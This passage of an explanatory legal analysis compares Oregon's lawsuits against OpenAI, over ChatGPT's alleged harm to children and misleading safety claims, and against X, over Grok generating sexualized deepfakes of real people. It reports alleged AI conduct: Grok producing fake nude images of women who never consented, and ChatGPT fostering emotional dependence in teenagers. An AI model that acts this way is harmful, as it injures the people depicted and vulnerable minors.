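| Related state suits | Florida in June, eight states in October | Virginia on the same day |
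| Product | Mostly private conversations | Images, millions of them posted publicly |
| People harmed | Children who use ChatGPT, and anyone they hurt | People in the pictures, who may never have used Grok |
| Main public evidence | Tests with set messages, reported deaths | Counts of public images, tests by journalists |
| Money sought | At least $2.035 billion in damages, plus civil penalties | Civil penalties and disgorgement, with no total |
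| Changes sought | Better age checks, working parental alerts, clearer information about risks | A permanent injunction against the practices |

The shared initiative reveals less about the two cases than it seems to. Baumhardt (2026), in *Oregon sues OpenAI for $2 billion, alleging it endangered children, misled public*, counts a similar suit against Meta as part of the initiative, presumably the one Oregon filed in 2023, three years before the initiative had a name. Duncan called the initiative "ongoing" when announcing the Grok suit, six days after the initiative launched.

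Its name also suits the OpenAI suit better, because that suit is entirely about children. Under 1 percent of the sexualized Grok images in the best-known sample appeared to show children, and most of the people pictured were women. Oregon's Grok complaint includes adults, but presenting the case as child protection makes it easy to overlook women, the largest group of victims.

### Who was misled

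Consumer protection law works best when a company tells a customer something false and that customer is harmed as a result. The OpenAI case comes close to that. A mother hears that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers and lets her son use it, and he comes to harm. Although the mother trusted the company and her son was the one hurt, they are in the same family and at least one of them had an account.

The Grok case has no such link for victims who never used X, so some of the worst harm is mainly evidence in a case about other people.

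The company assurances Oregon cites also look more useful to its case against OpenAI. The state alleges that OpenAI said ChatGPT for Teens had addressed existing safety gaps, which is a claim about what the product does that Oregon can test. The phrase "zero tolerance", which the state cites against X, might only describe an attitude.

Oregon's claim that OpenAI misled parents is in tension with its claim that OpenAI often failed to check that parents had consented. A father who was never asked for consent, and who didn't know his daughter used ChatGPT, probably never relied on OpenAI's statements about safety. The more often OpenAI skipped the check, the fewer parents it can have deceived in the ordinary sense. Oregon could answer that such a child was misled directly, or that a company that sets an age rule and doesn't enforce it has deceived everyone who believed the rule was real. The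 second answer is better, and it closely resembles what the state says about X's rules on sexual images.

The OpenAI case also involves victims who were not customers. If a teenager uses ChatGPT to plan an attack, the people he hurts are in much the same position as a woman who never used X but appears in a picture made by Grok.

Oregon calls both companies' conduct unconscionable, and here too the claim fits the OpenAI case better. The examples in Oregon's law concern businesses that exploit their own customers. Making a lonely 14-year-old dependent on a chatbot, if the state can prove that, is a recognisable modern form of such exploitation. Grok mostly gave its users what they asked for, and the people harmed were others.

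### What the states can prove

The harm from Grok's deepfakes is easy to trace because the images themselves injure the people they depict. It doesn't take an expert to explain why a woman would object to her friends and employer seeing a fake nude of her.

With ChatGPT, the harm also depends on what the user decides to do after the conversation. A child talks to the chatbot, perhaps for months, and then does something terrible. Illness, bullying, family trouble or other websites may have contributed, and the child may have turned to ChatGPT because they were already in danger. In individual cases, the conversation may be explicit enough to make its influence obvious. But measuring the harm across a whole state requires estimating how many children would have been all right without ChatGPT.

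Oregon could have avoided most of this by seeking only penalties and an injunction for deception. For either, it has to prove that OpenAI made false statements, and for penalties it also has to prove that the company acted wilfully. Because the state is claiming damages as well, it has to prove loss, and OpenAI can dispute every step between a conversation and a cost. If the judge rejects the damages claim, Oregon will still have a respectable case, but for much less money than the headline figure.

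Each case would be stronger with the kind of evidence available in the other. Researchers could count Grok's public pictures, but no one has published regular tests of its safeguards. Oregon has a test of ChatGPT with a fixed set of messages and a measured result, but no public count, because the conversations are private and only OpenAI can search them.

Oregon may get that count from OpenAI through the court, but it will be asking for records of children's private conversations. A judge would probably limit the request to samples with the names removed. The Grok app raises a similar problem, but the pictures on X were public from the start.

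The evidence of what the company knew is again more direct in the Grok cases. The pictures appeared on the company's own account for more than a week, and its chief executive was joking about them. In the October suits, states rely on whistleblowers and other insiders who say OpenAI should have known about the dangers, and Oregon can draw on the same people. ChatGPT for Teens could help either side. OpenAI built it because it knew that teenagers needed more protection, but having built it makes OpenAI harder to portray as indifferent than a company that put its image editor behind a paywall.

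The two companies' legal defences are more alike than their products. In both cases the company's own model produced the harmful material, which weakens a Section 230 defence, and TNW reports that courts have rejected that defence for chatbots. OpenAI may have the better free-speech argument, because an order limiting what a chatbot may discuss would restrict more lawful speech than an order against fake nudes.

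### What a court could order

According to Megaw, Oregon wants OpenAI to provide stronger age checks and better protection against harmful conversations, and to make its parental controls and alerts work as promised. It also wants clearer information about the risks of emotional dependence, self-harm, disordered eating and violence.

Two of these follow directly from a deception claim. A judge can order OpenAI to deliver the alerts or stop advertising them if they don't arrive as advertised, and to disclose a risk if it hid one. Better age checks are more controversial, because a company can't reliably identify children without collecting information about everyone, including adults who don't want to share their identification.

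Disclosure would do real good in the OpenAI case but very little in the Grok case. A parent who learns that alerts are unreliable can watch more closely or decide that a 13-year-old should wait. A notice on X that Grok may undress people in photographs would make the company more honest, but a woman who read it could protect herself only by removing every picture of herself from the network, including those other people had posted. To protect her, Oregon needs an order that changes what Grok can do, which is the kind of relief its consumer law is least suited to provide.
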